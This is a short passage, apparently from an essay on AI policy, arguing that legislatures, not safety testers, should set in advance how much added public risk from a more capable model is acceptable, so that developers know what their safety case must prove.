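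Someone also has to decide how much added harm is acceptable. Testers can estimate the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they have no special authority to decide what risk the public should bear so that programmers and scientists can have a better model. In June the US government made that decision within days and without publishing a standard. A legislature could set a standard in advance, and developers would then know what they had to prove in their safety case.
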